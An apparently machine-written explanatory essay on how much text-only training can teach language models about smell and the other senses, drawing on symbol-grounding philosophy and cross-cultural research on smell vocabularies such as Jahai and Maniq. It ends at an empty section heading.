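# What Text-Only Training Can and Cannot Teach About Sensory Experience

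## What it means for a language model to learn about the senses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of human writing. Much of that writing concerns the senses, such as descriptions of what people ate, how a burn throbbed, or what the street smelled like after rain. The program has no tongue, skin or nose, so whatever it has learned about taste, pain or smell came from other people's words. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers were debating how much words alone can teach about the senses well before such programs existed.

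A person who had never smelled cinnamon but had read everything ever written about it would know that the spice is the inner bark of a tree, that a compound called cinnamaldehyde accounts for most of the smell, that people describe it as warm and sweet, and that it goes with apples. They could write a convincing paragraph about a bakery. But it's far from obvious that they could pick out the cinnamon by smell from five unlabelled jars. And if they did, smelling it for the first time would seem to give them something that all the reading hadn't.

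### Four things a person can know about a smell

Writing most easily conveys the facts about a sensation, such as where it comes from, which molecule causes it, what people compare it to, and when they enjoy it. Someone with no sense of smell can learn these facts and state them correctly.

Relational structure is the pattern of similarities and differences among sensations. Cinnamon smells more like clove than like lemon, and not much like ammonia. The colour orange lies between red and yellow. A full set of such comparisons resembles a table of distances between towns. A person could draw a map from the table without having visited the towns, but they wouldn't know which direction was north.

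Recognition is the ability to tell, when the smell actually turns up, that this is cinnamon. It ties the word to the thing, and a table of distances doesn't obviously supply the tie. (William Molyneux raised the same issue about sight in the seventeenth century, when he asked whether a man born blind and then given sight would know by eye the shapes he had known by touch.)

Sensory quality is what a smell is like for whoever smells it. No instrument measures this directly. People know it from their own experience and assume that others have it too.

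Knowing facts about a smell, knowing how it relates to other smells, recognising it and experiencing it can occur separately. A dog can learn to recognise cinnamon without knowing any facts about it. A chemist who lost all sense of smell in infancy could learn the facts and the relations but still be unable to identify a smell from a jar. A gas sensor connected to a classifier can recognise a smell, though few people would say it experiences the smell. Most experiments on language models test facts and relations because both can be tested entirely in text.

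### How predicting words produces an embedding

Before training, developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign each token a list of numbers, often thousands long, called its embedding. The numbers are random at first.

Now take a sentence that begins "She dusted the porridge with". The network combines the embeddings of these tokens into one list, *h*, which stands for the context so far. To guess the next word it multiplies *h* with the list for each word in its vocabulary, number by number, and adds up the products. A large total counts as a high score. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

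P(word *w* | context) = exp(*h* · *u_w*) / Σ exp(*h* · *u_v*), summed over every word *v* in the vocabulary,

where *u_w* is the list for word *w*. The actual text settles what the right answer was. Suppose it was "cinnamon". The training procedure computes the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to "cinnamon". A probability of 0.2 makes an error of 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 makes an error of only 0.11. The procedure then nudges every number in the network in whichever direction would have made the error a little smaller, and moves on to the next word. It does this an enormous number of times.

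Nobody labels cinnamon and nutmeg as similar, but the two words follow many of the same openings. Each time one of them appears, the update pulls its list of numbers a little closer to the list for that context. Training therefore pulls words that share contexts towards the same places, even if the words never appear together. "Ammonia" appears in different contexts, so its list ends up elsewhere.

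The usual measure of closeness is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With invented lists of three numbers, (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for cinnamon, (0.8, 0.9, 0.2) for nutmeg and (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) for ammonia, the cosine is 0.99 between cinnamon and nutmeg and 0.30 between cinnamon and ammonia. In a real model, the list for a word also changes with the surrounding text as it passes through the network, so "cinnamon" in a recipe and "Cinnamon" as a cat's name end up with different numbers.

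The procedure learns similarity in how people use words, which is not quite the same as similarity in how things smell. Coffee and tea share nearly all their contexts (cups, mornings, milk) but smell quite different, so an embedding can place them close together for reasons unrelated to smell. Only a comparison with human judgments can show whether the embedding preserves information about smell and whether someone can extract it.

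### What a correlation with human ratings measures

That comparison is usually a correlation. In a made-up example, people rate how much four things smell like cinnamon, from 0 to 10, and their average ratings are 9 for clove, 6 for vanilla, 3 for lemon and 2 for ammonia. A model asked the same question answers 7, 8, 5 and 4. The human ratings average 5 and the model's average 6. To calculate the correlation, we subtract the matching average from each rating, multiply the two differences for each smell, and add the products, which gives 14. We then divide by a measure of how spread out the two sets of ratings are, here √(30 × 10) or about 17.3, to get a correlation of 0.81. Correlations range from −1 (one set falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line).

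The correlation measures whether the model's ratings rise and fall with the human ones, not whether they agree in size. If the model had answered 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the correlation would be the same. With only four smells, two unrelated sets of ratings would reach 0.81 or more about one time in ten, so serious studies use many more.

People disagree about smells, so it is fairer to compare the model's correlation with a typical person's than with a perfect score of 1. A high correlation also doesn't show how the model produced its ratings. It may have inferred them from scattered descriptions, or its training text may have included a published table of the same ratings. Either way, the correlation doesn't show that the model could identify cinnamon by smell.

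### Which senses current models receive

Strictly text-only training has become rare among the leading models. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs for every current Claude model, including Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers a slightly older Claude, also list text and images as inputs and mark audio and video as unsupported. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video. TrustList's software directory entry *Gemini 4 Neon*, citing Google's developer pages, lists the same four plus PDF files for the model Google released on 18 November 2026. Among models that anyone can download, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that takes in raw audio and image patches directly, with no separate component to translate them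 first.

None of these lists includes smell, taste or touch. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has entries for models that generate images, music and video and models that control robots, but none for smell or taste.

Sensors for touch and smell already exist. In *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, a survey from the MIT Media Lab, Liang (2026) describes gloves and fingertip sensors that let robots feel what they grasp, but he calls smell and taste "understudied". Gas sensors can detect the airborne molecules that carry a smell, and researchers have begun to build datasets from their readings, but the standard laboratory instrument is poorly suited to collecting data on the scale used to train language models. The roboticist Kordel France told the journalist Philip Maughan, in *Why AI Needs A Sense Of Smell*, that such an instrument needs six hours for each sample, sells for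 roughly $500,000 and takes up as much room as a refrigerator. Maughan also reports that the number of papers on artificial smell stayed flat between 2015 and 2025, while the number on machine vision and language rose by orders of magnitude.

Maughan traces a headline about an AI that had started "tasting" colours and shapes to a language model that had repeated associations from its training text. The associations were ones that people make, linking sweet things with pink and round shapes, and sour things with yellow.

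This leaves smell and taste as the cleanest tests of what text can teach, followed closely by touch. When a model trained on millions of photographs does well on questions about colour, nobody can be sure whether it learned the answers from text or from images. Photographs don't record smells, so with respect to smell the leading models are still text-only, apart from whatever they can infer from pictures of things that smell.

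### Harnad's dictionary

The standard argument for doubting that words alone could be enough comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad considers someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage, with difficulty, by relying on that language and on knowledge of the world, as codebreakers have done with ancient scripts. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning Chinese as a *first* language, because each entry leads only to other entries. A footnote extends the point to "the entire body of Chinese-language literature", which closely resembles the text companies now use to train language models.

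Harnad's remedy was to ground words by connecting them, directly or through other words, to something that isn't a word. He proposed two layers beneath language. The first consists of internal copies of what reaches the senses, which let a creature judge whether two inputs are alike. The second filters those copies down to the features that mark out a category, which lets the creature name what is in front of it. Harnad stresses that judging likeness and naming are separate abilities. For example, a person could tell two smells apart without knowing what either of them was. Once some names are grounded this way, the rest of language can get its grounding from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra on first seeing one.

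Harnad aimed his argument at programs that shuffled symbols according to explicit rules, and he exempted neural networks because they don't work that way. Language models are neural networks, but the networks Harnad had in mind learned from sensory input. A language model learns about smell only from words, so the argument still seems largely to apply. Philosophers have since restated the worry as the vector grounding problem, which concerns systems that compute with lists of numbers.

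The main reply is that the pattern of words in human writing isn't arbitrary, because the world helped to cause it. People write "cinnamon" near "clove" and "warm" partly because of how cinnamon smells. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) builds on this to propose a solution to Harnad's problem, in which the right patterns of words occurring together, caused in the right way, would be all the grounding that a model's output needs. The paper offers this as an idea to take seriously, not as an established result. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that any grounding in such a system is borrowed from the people who wrote the text, and that the model can't add to it and can only lose some of it by making things up.

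In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that components in a network's middle layers gather information about the surroundings and use it to predict words. They interpret this as evidence that grounding can emerge without anyone training for it. But the mechanism needs information about the surroundings in the input, and for smell, a current model can get at most a written description of them.

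### The octopus on the cable

Thirty years after Harnad, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) turned the worry into an argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, or what a speaker is trying to get across. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. A model trained only on text is given many expressions but no intents, so they conclude that it has no way to learn how the two pair up.

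In their famous illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is excellent at spotting statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how the building went, the octopus has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" appear in the same sort of sentences as "mango" and "nails", so it sends back the kind of praise that B used to send. A is satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Later, a bear attacks A, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

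Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear question on GPT-2, a language model of the time, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller say explicitly that their argument holds however much text the octopus has overheard. They also grant that networks learn which words are similar, but they regard this as a weak reflection of meaning. The remark in the story most relevant to the senses is that the octopus could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of physical objects, which is the test with the jars.

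Bender and Koller's octopus argument has held up poorly as a prediction about conversation. David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that OpenAI tested a text-only and an image-reading version of GPT-4 on a range of standardised exams, and that the two usually scored about the same. A system that passes law-school exams could probably also give some advice about fending off a bear, which Bender and Koller said their octopus could not do. They can answer that, on their definition of meaning, a system could produce all the right replies without grasping what any speaker intends. The disagreement is therefore partly over what to call meaning. Some philosophers locate meaning in how a system's internal states relate to one another, and on that view text can teach quite a lot of it.

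A second reply disputes the inference from "only text" to "no way to learn". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews the debate and describes Anders Søgaard's argument that reference is probably learnable from raw text. Patterns of word co-occurrence are stable across languages and even across kinds of data. If the relations among smell words match the relations among smells as people perceive them, aligning the two might reveal which word goes with which smell. The paper also reports a less encouraging formal result from Merrill and colleagues, who showed that a learner can emulate meaning from text alone when each expression has the same value everywhere, but that this emulation can become uncomputable when an expression's value changes with context. Smell words do seem to change with context. For example, "sharp" describes a different quality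 in cheese than in vinegar.

Bender and Koller concede that a collection of computer code includes tests pairing a program's inputs with its outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Writing about smell has something similar. Maughan describes public datasets in which perfumers attach words such as "floral" or "resinous" to known chemical compounds. A compound's name is still only text, but a chemist with the right instrument can check whether that compound is in the air of a room.

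### Thinking without senses

Chalmers, who first gave his paper as an address in January 2023, challenges the assumption behind both arguments. He sets out the reasoning as a syllogism: language models lack senses, genuine thought requires senses, and so language models lack genuine thought. He disputes the second premise by describing a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. Such a being might start with arithmetic and judge that one plus one is two. This description seems to contain no contradiction, so he takes the being to be possible unless someone can show a hidden reason why it isn't.

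Chalmers then looks for one. The most promising candidate is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience. He thinks the evidence in humans supports only a weaker version, in which *some* concepts do, plausibly including "red" but not "two".

He then adds the ability to read and write, which makes the being more like a language model. It can now learn the name "Obama" from sentences about Obama and think about the man himself, as most people who have never met him do, because the name reached it through a chain of speakers that starts with Obama. In the same way, it could think about actual cinnamon without ever having encountered any.

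Chalmers says a thinker without senses could not fully possess concepts such as "red", "painful" and "loud". It would hold them partially, by deferring to people who do have them or by grasping their mathematical structure, like Mary, the colour scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He does not claim that language models think, only that their lack of senses doesn't settle whether they do.

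One objection is that being able to imagine a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses, is weak evidence that one could exist. Chalmers grants that some undiscovered feature of thought might tie it to sensing. His defence is strongest for thoughts about numbers, logic or a person such as Obama, and weakest for sensory subjects such as the smell of cinnamon. He concedes that a system without senses has only a partial grasp of sensory words, which gives his opponents much of what they wanted, at least for those words.

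### What each claim predicts for smell

All three positions allow that a model trained only on text can produce true sentences about cinnamon, but none implies that reading gives it the sensory quality. Harnad says that even full grounding does not guarantee subjective meaning, and for Chalmers, whether a model experiences that quality depends on whether language models are conscious at all. The positions differ on whether the model could recognize cinnamon and on what it would need in order to acquire what text does not provide.

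If Harnad is right, reading alone cannot teach a system to recognise cinnamon by smell. But once it has learned a few dozen basic smells directly, it should be able to recognise others from descriptions, as in the zebra example. A system that can recognise cinnamon, cardamom and clove should then recognise a spiced tea the first time it smells one, knowing only the recipe. This may be hard to test with smell because, as Maughan notes, molecules in a mixture often strengthen or mask one another in ways that nobody can predict. A failure might therefore be due more to how smells mix than to a flaw in Harnad's account.

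If Bender and Koller are right, a text-only model will judge similarity roughly correctly, since similar words appear in similar contexts, but will fail to match words to samples however much text it has. It will also struggle in conversations that call for new connections between words and things. A cook who describes an odd smell from a dish that no one has written about, and asks the model what went wrong, is in much the same position as A in their thought experiment, who asks an octopus that has learned only from text how to fend off a bear.

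On Chalmers's view, a text-only model should be able to refer to the smell of cinnamon, reason about it, and work out how it relates to other smells, but its concept of the smell would remain incomplete. He also expects that adding a sense won't improve a powerful model's answers to written questions, as long as the models with and without that sense have had the same information in some form. He tentatively leans towards the view that a text-only model given a written-out version of an image is already doing something like sensing. For smell, the equivalent would be a gas sensor's readings typed out as numbers. If a model with a working electronic nose answered written questions about smell much better than a text-only model given the same readings as text, that would be evidence against his prediction about adding a sense.

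## How well languages put smells into words

A language model can learn about the smell of cinnamon only what people have put into words, and scholars long believed that people could say very little about any smell. The German physiologist Hans Henning wrote in 1916 that "olfactory abstraction is impossible". He argued that we can see the white that jasmine, camphor and milk share, but that nobody can pick out a shared smell in the same way. Wnuk and Majid (2014), in *Revisiting the limits of language*, collect similar opinions, including Kant's remark that people can only compare smells with other sensations, and Dan Sperber's claim in the 1970s that no language seemed to classify smells the way languages classify colours.

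### What happens when English speakers name smells

Laboratory results seemed to bear this out. In a typical experiment, people sniff everyday things such as coffee, peanut butter and chocolate from an opaque jar, and they name only about half correctly. Majid and Burenhult (2014), in *Odors are expressible in language*, remark that anyone who did this badly with objects they could see would be diagnosed with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage. The philosopher Martina, in *Smell identification and the role of labels*, lists results from Western studies that range from 26% to about 60% correct. People name familiar objects such as fruits and vehicles by sight with over 90% accuracy, according to *Cues for odor naming affect performance and brain connectivity*.

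Researchers disagree about why people fail to name smells. The review chapter *Knowing what we smell* argues that people can't identify what they are smelling, not that they have trouble finding the word. The "tip-of-the-nose" state, in which people feel that they know a smell and are about to recall its name, fits this view. Martina notes that people in this state usually can't give the first letter or the length of the word, as they often can when a person's name escapes them. On the other hand, *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that children could name only 15% of hazardous smells but could correctly identify 79% of them, which looks more like a shortage of words.

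English has few words for smells themselves. Majid (2021), in *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology*, offers "stinky", "fragrant" and "musty" as candidates for basic smell words. A basic smell word must be a single word that everybody knows, and it must apply to many kinds of things without naming any of them. "Fruity" and "chocolatey" fail because they name a source. "Petrichor", the smell of rain after a dry spell, fails because few people know it and it applies to only one source. For most smells, English speakers therefore name a source, as in "smells like banana", or say whether they like the smell.

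Source-based answers vary a great deal from person to person. Martina reproduces the answers that the psychologist Trygg Engen got when he gave people an artificial lemon smell. Twelve people said "lemon". Others said air freshener, candy, magic markers, pine, orange or a lemon-scented furniture polish. Martina thinks that many of these others got something right, though a strict marker would accept only "lemon". For Martina, describing a perfume as "lavender" means that it smells relevantly like lavender, not that it contains any, and one smell can be like several things. Benzaldehyde, for example, smells equally of almond, marzipan and maraschino cherry. French speakers who smelled eugenol answered either "cloves" or "dentist", and both were right, since eugenol is in cloves and in dental fillings.

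If Martina is correct, readers can learn a good deal about how smells relate to one another from source-based descriptions. Someone with no sense of smell who reads that a substance smells of both almond and marzipan can infer that almond and marzipan smell alike. But these descriptions explain each smell in terms of another, so a reader who has smelled none of them is in much the same position as the learner with Harnad's Chinese dictionary.

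Some critics reject the jar test. The smell blog First Nerve (2015) calls poor odour naming a laboratory artifact. If someone asks whether a neighbour is grilling dinner, "It smells like hamburgers" is a quick answer and precise enough to be useful. Hardly anyone can name the key a song is in, either. *Why human olfaction should not be modeled on theories and tasks* goes further and argues that naming smells isn't an important job for the human nose, because people need to talk about the dangers and pleasures that smells signal rather than the smells themselves. These are fair points about everyday life in English, but they don't explain why some communities do well on the same test.

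### Measuring agreement with Simpson's index

To compare languages, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on an official right answer. They use codability, which is how consistently the speakers of a language give the same name to the same stimulus. The usual formula is Simpson's diversity index, which ecologists use to describe how varied the species in a habitat are:

D = Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

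Here *n* is the number of answers that used a particular name, *N* is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all the names people gave.

Suppose ten speakers smell cinnamon. Four say "cinnamon", two say "spicy", and the other four each give a unique answer. The four "cinnamon" answers contribute 4 × 3 = 12, the two "spicy" answers contribute 2 × 1 = 2, and each unique answer contributes 1 × 0 = 0. Dividing the total of 14 by 10 × 9 = 90 gives an index of about 0.16. If eight speakers had said "cinnamon" and the other two had each given a unique answer, the total would be 8 × 7 = 56 and the index about 0.62.

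The number is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. It is 0 when everybody gives a different answer and 1 when everybody gives the same one.

The index measures only agreement. It would be 1 if all ten speakers called the cinnamon "clove", or if they all said "nice", which tells a listener almost nothing about the smell. So studies of codability usually also record how long the answers are and what sort of words people choose.

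### Jahai and English speakers

Majid and Burenhult used all three measures with speakers of Jahai, a language of nomadic hunter-gatherers in the mountain rainforest along the Malaysia-Thailand border. They tested ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age, most of whom had no more than a high school education. Each man smelled twelve scratch-and-sniff odours, including cinnamon, turpentine, chocolate, petrol, soap and onion, and answered "What smell is this?" in his own language. Each also named the colours of 80 chips, covering 20 hues at four levels of brightness.

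The English speakers agreed well about the colours and very little about the smells. The Jahai agreed as much about smells as about colours, and agreed more about smells than the English speakers did. They did so even though the odours came from a standard American smell test and were familiar to the Americans but not to them, and even though all the Jahai men smoked, compared with four of the Americans.

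Answer length showed the same pattern. Jahai speakers' answers averaged 4.6 letters for a smell and 4.9 for a colour, while English speakers' averaged 65.9 for a smell and 14.5 for a colour. One American who smelled cinnamon said "I don't know how to say that", tried "sweet", remembered a gum that tasted like it, and after several more attempts settled on the gum's brand, Big Red. Counting all of each person's answers, instead of only the first, did not change the result.

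Jahai and English speakers differed most clearly in the type of word they used. Majid and Burenhult sorted the answers into abstract words such as "blue" or "musty", source-based descriptions such as "like a banana", and evaluations such as "disgusting". The Jahai used abstract words 99% of the time for both smells and colours. English speakers used mostly abstract words for colours and mostly source-based descriptions for smells, even though the researchers generously counted "fruity" as abstract.

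With small groups of men and only a dozen smells, the test could have missed a modest gap between smells and colours in Jahai. But the gap between the two languages was far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

### What an abstract smell word covers

Jahai has about a dozen basic smell words, all of them verbs, so a speaker says roughly that a thing "stinks" or "is musty". Majid and Burenhult list the things that each one typically describes, including these:

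| Jahai word | Rough meaning | Typical sources |
|---|---|---|
| *cŋəs* | to smell edible, tasty | cooked food, sweets |
| *ltpɨt* | to be fragrant | flowers, ripe fruit, perfume, soap, bearcat |
| *cŋɛs* | to have a stinging smell | petrol, smoke, bat droppings, some millipedes |
| *pʔus* | to be musty | old dwellings, mushrooms, stale food |
| *haʔɛ̃t* | to stink | faeces, rotten meat, prawn paste |
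| *plʔeŋ* | to smell of blood, fish or meat | blood, raw fish, raw meat |

The bearcat is a forest animal whose smell people often compare to popcorn. Bearcats and soap have only their smell in common, as do petrol and bat droppings, so these words pick out a quality that very different things share, as "white" does for jasmine and milk. Henning thought nobody could do this with smells.

Many Jahai smell words convey practical advice. The Jahai don't necessarily dislike a *pʔus* smell in mushrooms or dead wood, but they won't eat cooked food that has one. They also have a word for a bloody smell that attracts tigers, and their examples are squirrel blood and crushed head lice.

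Maniq, the language of 250 to 300 nomadic hunter-gatherers in southern Thailand, is another such language. Wnuk and Majid found fifteen smell terms in it. When they asked eight speakers what has each smell, the speakers listed two to sixteen things per word. For *lspəs*, a fragrant smell, they named wild tubers, bearcats, clean dry clothes and a newly built shelter. Another word is mainly for the smell of the sun, and another mainly for millipedes. Several of the words have close relatives in Jahai with much the same range, so the meanings seem to have a common core.

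Wnuk and Majid also studied how the fifteen words relate to one another. Since the Maniq don't read, eleven speakers heard the words three at a time and said which was the odd one out. The researchers used these choices to estimate how similar the words were, then looked for the fewest dimensions that could reproduce those similarities. One dimension fitted poorly, but two fitted well. Eight speakers then rated each smell for pleasantness, edibility, danger and three other properties. One dimension followed pleasantness most closely, and the other followed danger. A second method also produced two dimensions, but these left about 40% of the variation in the judgments unexplained, so the words probably differ in other ways too.

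The speakers in that experiment compared words without smelling anything, and their comparisons yielded an orderly map of smells. Unlike a language model, they had a lifetime of smelling to draw on. But the result means that a vocabulary of smell can hold relational structure in the same way colour words do.

Majid's review documents large smell vocabularies well beyond the Malay Peninsula, in Africa, Asia and the Americas, among farmers and herders as well as hunter-gatherers. Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador, forms its fifteen basic smell terms with a grammatical marker used only for smell. Seri, a language of Mexico, has smell metaphors for anger, nightmares and bad weather.

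### Smells without an obvious source

People are likely to describe the smell of a banana as "banana". In *Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures*, Majid, Burenhult and colleagues (2018) therefore used 37 odours that each consisted of a single type of molecule and did not correspond to any one object. They thought this might lead Western speakers to give more abstract answers. They also added smells of meat, mould, decay and faeces, because most smell tests favour fruit and flowers. Thirty Jahai and thirty Dutch speakers took part, half of them women in each group.

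About 65% of the Dutch speakers' answers named a source, such as flowers, ammonia or manure, and another 5% described a scene, such as standing behind a garbage truck or a house that nobody airs. Only about 2% used an abstract smell word, compared with 99.5% of the Jahai speakers' answers. Out of 1,110 chances to name a smell, the Jahai gave 22 different answers and the Dutch gave 707.

The Jahai were also much quicker, starting to speak after about 2 seconds on average, while the Dutch took more than 13. The average time to a first answer with some content, not counting replies like "I don't know", was 2.7 seconds for the Jahai and 17.3 for the Dutch.

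Part of the difference may be that the two groups were doing different tasks. A Dutch speaker who says "manure" has to work out what might have produced the smell, and with these molecules there was no single right answer. A Jahai speaker only has to decide what kind of smell it is. English speakers do the same with colours, since they can say "yellow" without knowing whether they are looking at a lemon or a taxi.

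A small vocabulary also makes agreement easier. Two people choosing at random among the 19 abstract words the Jahai used, with each word equally likely, would match about one time in 19, an index of only 0.05. But if most speakers relied on one or two catch-all words, they could score high while saying very little. To see whether the words followed the odours, the researchers drew a map that places odours close together when people give them the same names. Two dimensions of the map captured 42% of the variation in the Jahai answers and 18.5% in the Dutch ones. The Jahai words also separated pleasant odours from unpleasant ones. So the Jahai were agreeing about something in the smells. Still, their words are broad. A listener learns more from a correct "banana" than from *ltpɨt*, and the index doesn't measure that difference.

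During the test, a camera recorded each person's face, and a trained coder noted which muscles moved in the first two seconds. Although the Dutch and the Jahai talk about smells so differently, their facial reactions were similar on the whole. Odours that made more Dutch people lower their brows or tighten their eyelids tended to do the same to the Jahai, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.52. The correlation for the raised lip corners of a smile was 0.36. These correlations are moderate, and five of the eleven movements showed no reliable match. But the results suggest that people feel an initial liking or disgust before they put a smell into words, and that this reaction varies less between cultures than the words do.

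### Twenty languages

To find out how typical English is, Majid, Roberts and colleagues ran naming tests in 20 languages, including three unrelated sign languages (*Differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, 2018). The 313 participants produced 44,091 descriptions of colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. The researchers computed Simpson's index for each item, then ranked the senses within each language.

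A tradition going back to Aristotle ranks sight first, then hearing, with smell, touch and taste lower down. If the human brain made some senses easier to put into words than others, every language should show roughly the same order. The 20 languages produced 13 different orders, and none matched the traditional one, though English came closest. Malay speakers agreed most about shapes and least about smells, while speakers of Umpila, an Australian Aboriginal language, did the reverse. Farsi and Lao speakers agreed completely on what to call each of the five tastes, but users of British Sign Language struggled with them.

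Smell still scored low almost everywhere. In the single order that best fitted all the languages, colour and taste ranked highest and smell lowest. People also described smells by their source or with an evaluation more often than they did most other stimuli. The exception was the Umpila, who were hunter-gatherers. The index for smell was 0.31 among hunter-gatherers and 0.10 among everyone else, which means two random answers to the same smell would match about three times in ten rather than once in ten.

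The Umpila were the only hunter-gatherers in the sample, so that comparison sets one community against nineteen. The Jahai results strengthen it by pointing the same way, but on its own it can't separate hunting and gathering from anything else that is special about the Umpila.

### The objection that smell is still the worst-named sense

The psychologists Jonas Olofsson and Stephen Pierzchajlo concluded from the same results that odour naming is "uniquely poor", because agreement averaged over all the languages was lowest for smell. Majid (2021), in *Olfactory language requires an integrative and interdisciplinary approach*, replies that the average hides how much the sense people name best depends on the language they speak. Both statements are true. Naming smells consistently is rare, but the Umpila show that it's possible.

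Olofsson and Pierzchajlo also point out, as does Martina, that even Jahai speakers agree less on names for smells than Westerners do on names for colours. Majid and Burenhult's own figures support this, since the Jahai did about equally well with smells and colours, and English speakers did better than the Jahai with colours. So "as easy to name as colours" implies less agreement in Jahai than an English speaker would expect. Several Jahai colour words are loans from Malay.

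The objection doesn't affect comparisons of how different groups name smells, though, where the Jahai clearly did better than the Americans and the Dutch. It also assumes that a set of smells and a set of colours can be equally fair samples. Colour researchers can pick evenly spaced chips because they have an agreed map of how similar colours look. As Majid points out, nobody has such a map for smells, so researchers mostly use pleasant food and flower odours. Languages with basic smell words make more distinctions among unpleasant smells, so the usual tests may understate what their speakers can do, though it isn't clear by how much.

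### Culture, ecology or biology

Besides being hunter-gatherers, the Jahai and the Maniq speak related languages, live in tropical rainforest and are physically alike, and any of these things might account for their smell vocabularies. To separate these possible causes, *Hunter-Gatherer Olfaction Is Special* (Majid and Kruspe, 2018) compared two peoples of the Malay Peninsula who speak closely related languages and live in the same kind of forest. The Semaq Beri are traditionally mobile hunter-gatherers. The Semelai traditionally grew rice in clearings they cut and burned in the forest, and collected forest products to trade.

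About twenty Semaq Beri and about twenty Semelai named smells and colours. The Semaq Beri agreed with each other equally well about both, and used abstract words for 86% of the smells. The Semelai agreed much less about smells than about colours, and 56% of their smell answers named a source. Across both tasks, the two groups had about the same level of agreement, but it was higher among the Semaq Beri for smells and among the Semelai for colours.

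The result weakens the ecological explanation, because the Semelai live in the rainforest too. On that explanation, people there might rely on their noses because the forest is dim, warm, humid and full of things that smell. Majid's review also mentions hints of elaborate smell language among Siberian hunter-gatherers, who live in a very different climate, though nobody has studied this systematically. A weaker version of the idea, based on people's immediate surroundings, could still be true, because the Semelai lived in clearings and the Semaq Beri inside the forest.

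The result also shows that having smell words doesn't mean people will use them. Semelai has such words, but its speakers mostly didn't use them in the test. Majid and Kruspe report that the Semelai have a taboo on using smell words in the forest, while the Semaq Beri use theirs wherever they are. The Semaq Beri also believe that each person has their own odour, and that a brother and sister who sit too close together mix their odours in a way that amounts to incest. Such beliefs give people reason to talk about smell every day.

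Majid and Kruspe conclude that how people make their living is the critical factor, but they acknowledge that the contrast between hunter-gatherers and others covers many smaller differences. The Semelai participants had more schooling on average, and most of them tapped rubber for a living. Comparing only two communities can't show which of these differences matters. "Culture" is therefore the best-supported explanation, but a broad one. The 20-language study provides some support for it from other senses. Communities that make patterned pottery agreed more about shapes (0.51 against 0.20), and communities with specialist musicians agreed more about sounds (0.27 against 0.11). However, the researchers tested many such links and found support for only a handful. Traditional dyes and paints, for instance, weren't reliably associated with better colour naming.

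One of the two kinds of biological explanation appeals to human biology in general. Different researchers have proposed that the connection between the brain's smell and language areas is too weak, that it is too direct, so that smell information reaches the language areas in a raw state, or that signals for smells and words interfere with each other. All three proposals can explain why English and Dutch speakers struggle to put smells into words, but none can explain, without some addition, why the Jahai do it in two seconds.

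The other kind appeals to genetic differences between populations. Majid cites a study of more than 11,000 Icelanders in which variation in smell receptors correlated with how well people named particular odours. The peoples of the Malay Peninsula are genetically distinct from one another, but nobody has compared their receptor genes, so genes may play some part. Majid and Kruspe point out, however, that receptor genes affect how well someone perceives a smell, which is separate from naming it. A genetic account of naming would probably have to involve genes that affect how the brain is wired.

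Practice also seems to matter within a single population. *Psycholinguistic variables matter in odor naming* found that people named a smell correctly more often when its name was a common word. Majid gives coffee as an easy case and cinnamon as a hard one, and says the effect remains after accounting for how familiar the smell is. Wine experts agree with one another when they describe wines, but they do no better than anyone else with coffee or everyday smells, so their training seems to have taught them a way of talking about wine without improving the rest of their smell vocabulary. These differences would be hard to explain if the difficulty of naming smells lay wholly in the nose or the brain's wiring.

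Small smell vocabularies are therefore common, but human anatomy doesn't impose them. Majid reports that English speakers have used the same strategies, such as naming a smell's source, since at least the 1660s, and there is no sign that English ever had a set of basic smell words. A language model trained mostly on English learns the same habits. Text in other languages could teach it different smell words, but the languages whose smell words researchers have studied most closely have very little writing. Before Wnuk began work on Maniq in 2009, the published record of the language consisted of word lists. But Thai and Cantonese, also on Majid's map of languages with sizeable smell vocabularies, have millions of speakers and a great deal of text.

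## What part of sensory experience reaches the training text

A sensation reaches a language model only if somebody notices it, finds words for it, and puts them in text that a developer later collects. Most sensations don't meet all three conditions. Millions of people smell coffee every morning, for example, but hardly any of them write about it. Even speakers of languages with many smell words and plenty of text, such as Thai and Cantonese, may not write about what they smell.

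### How often English writers mention each sense

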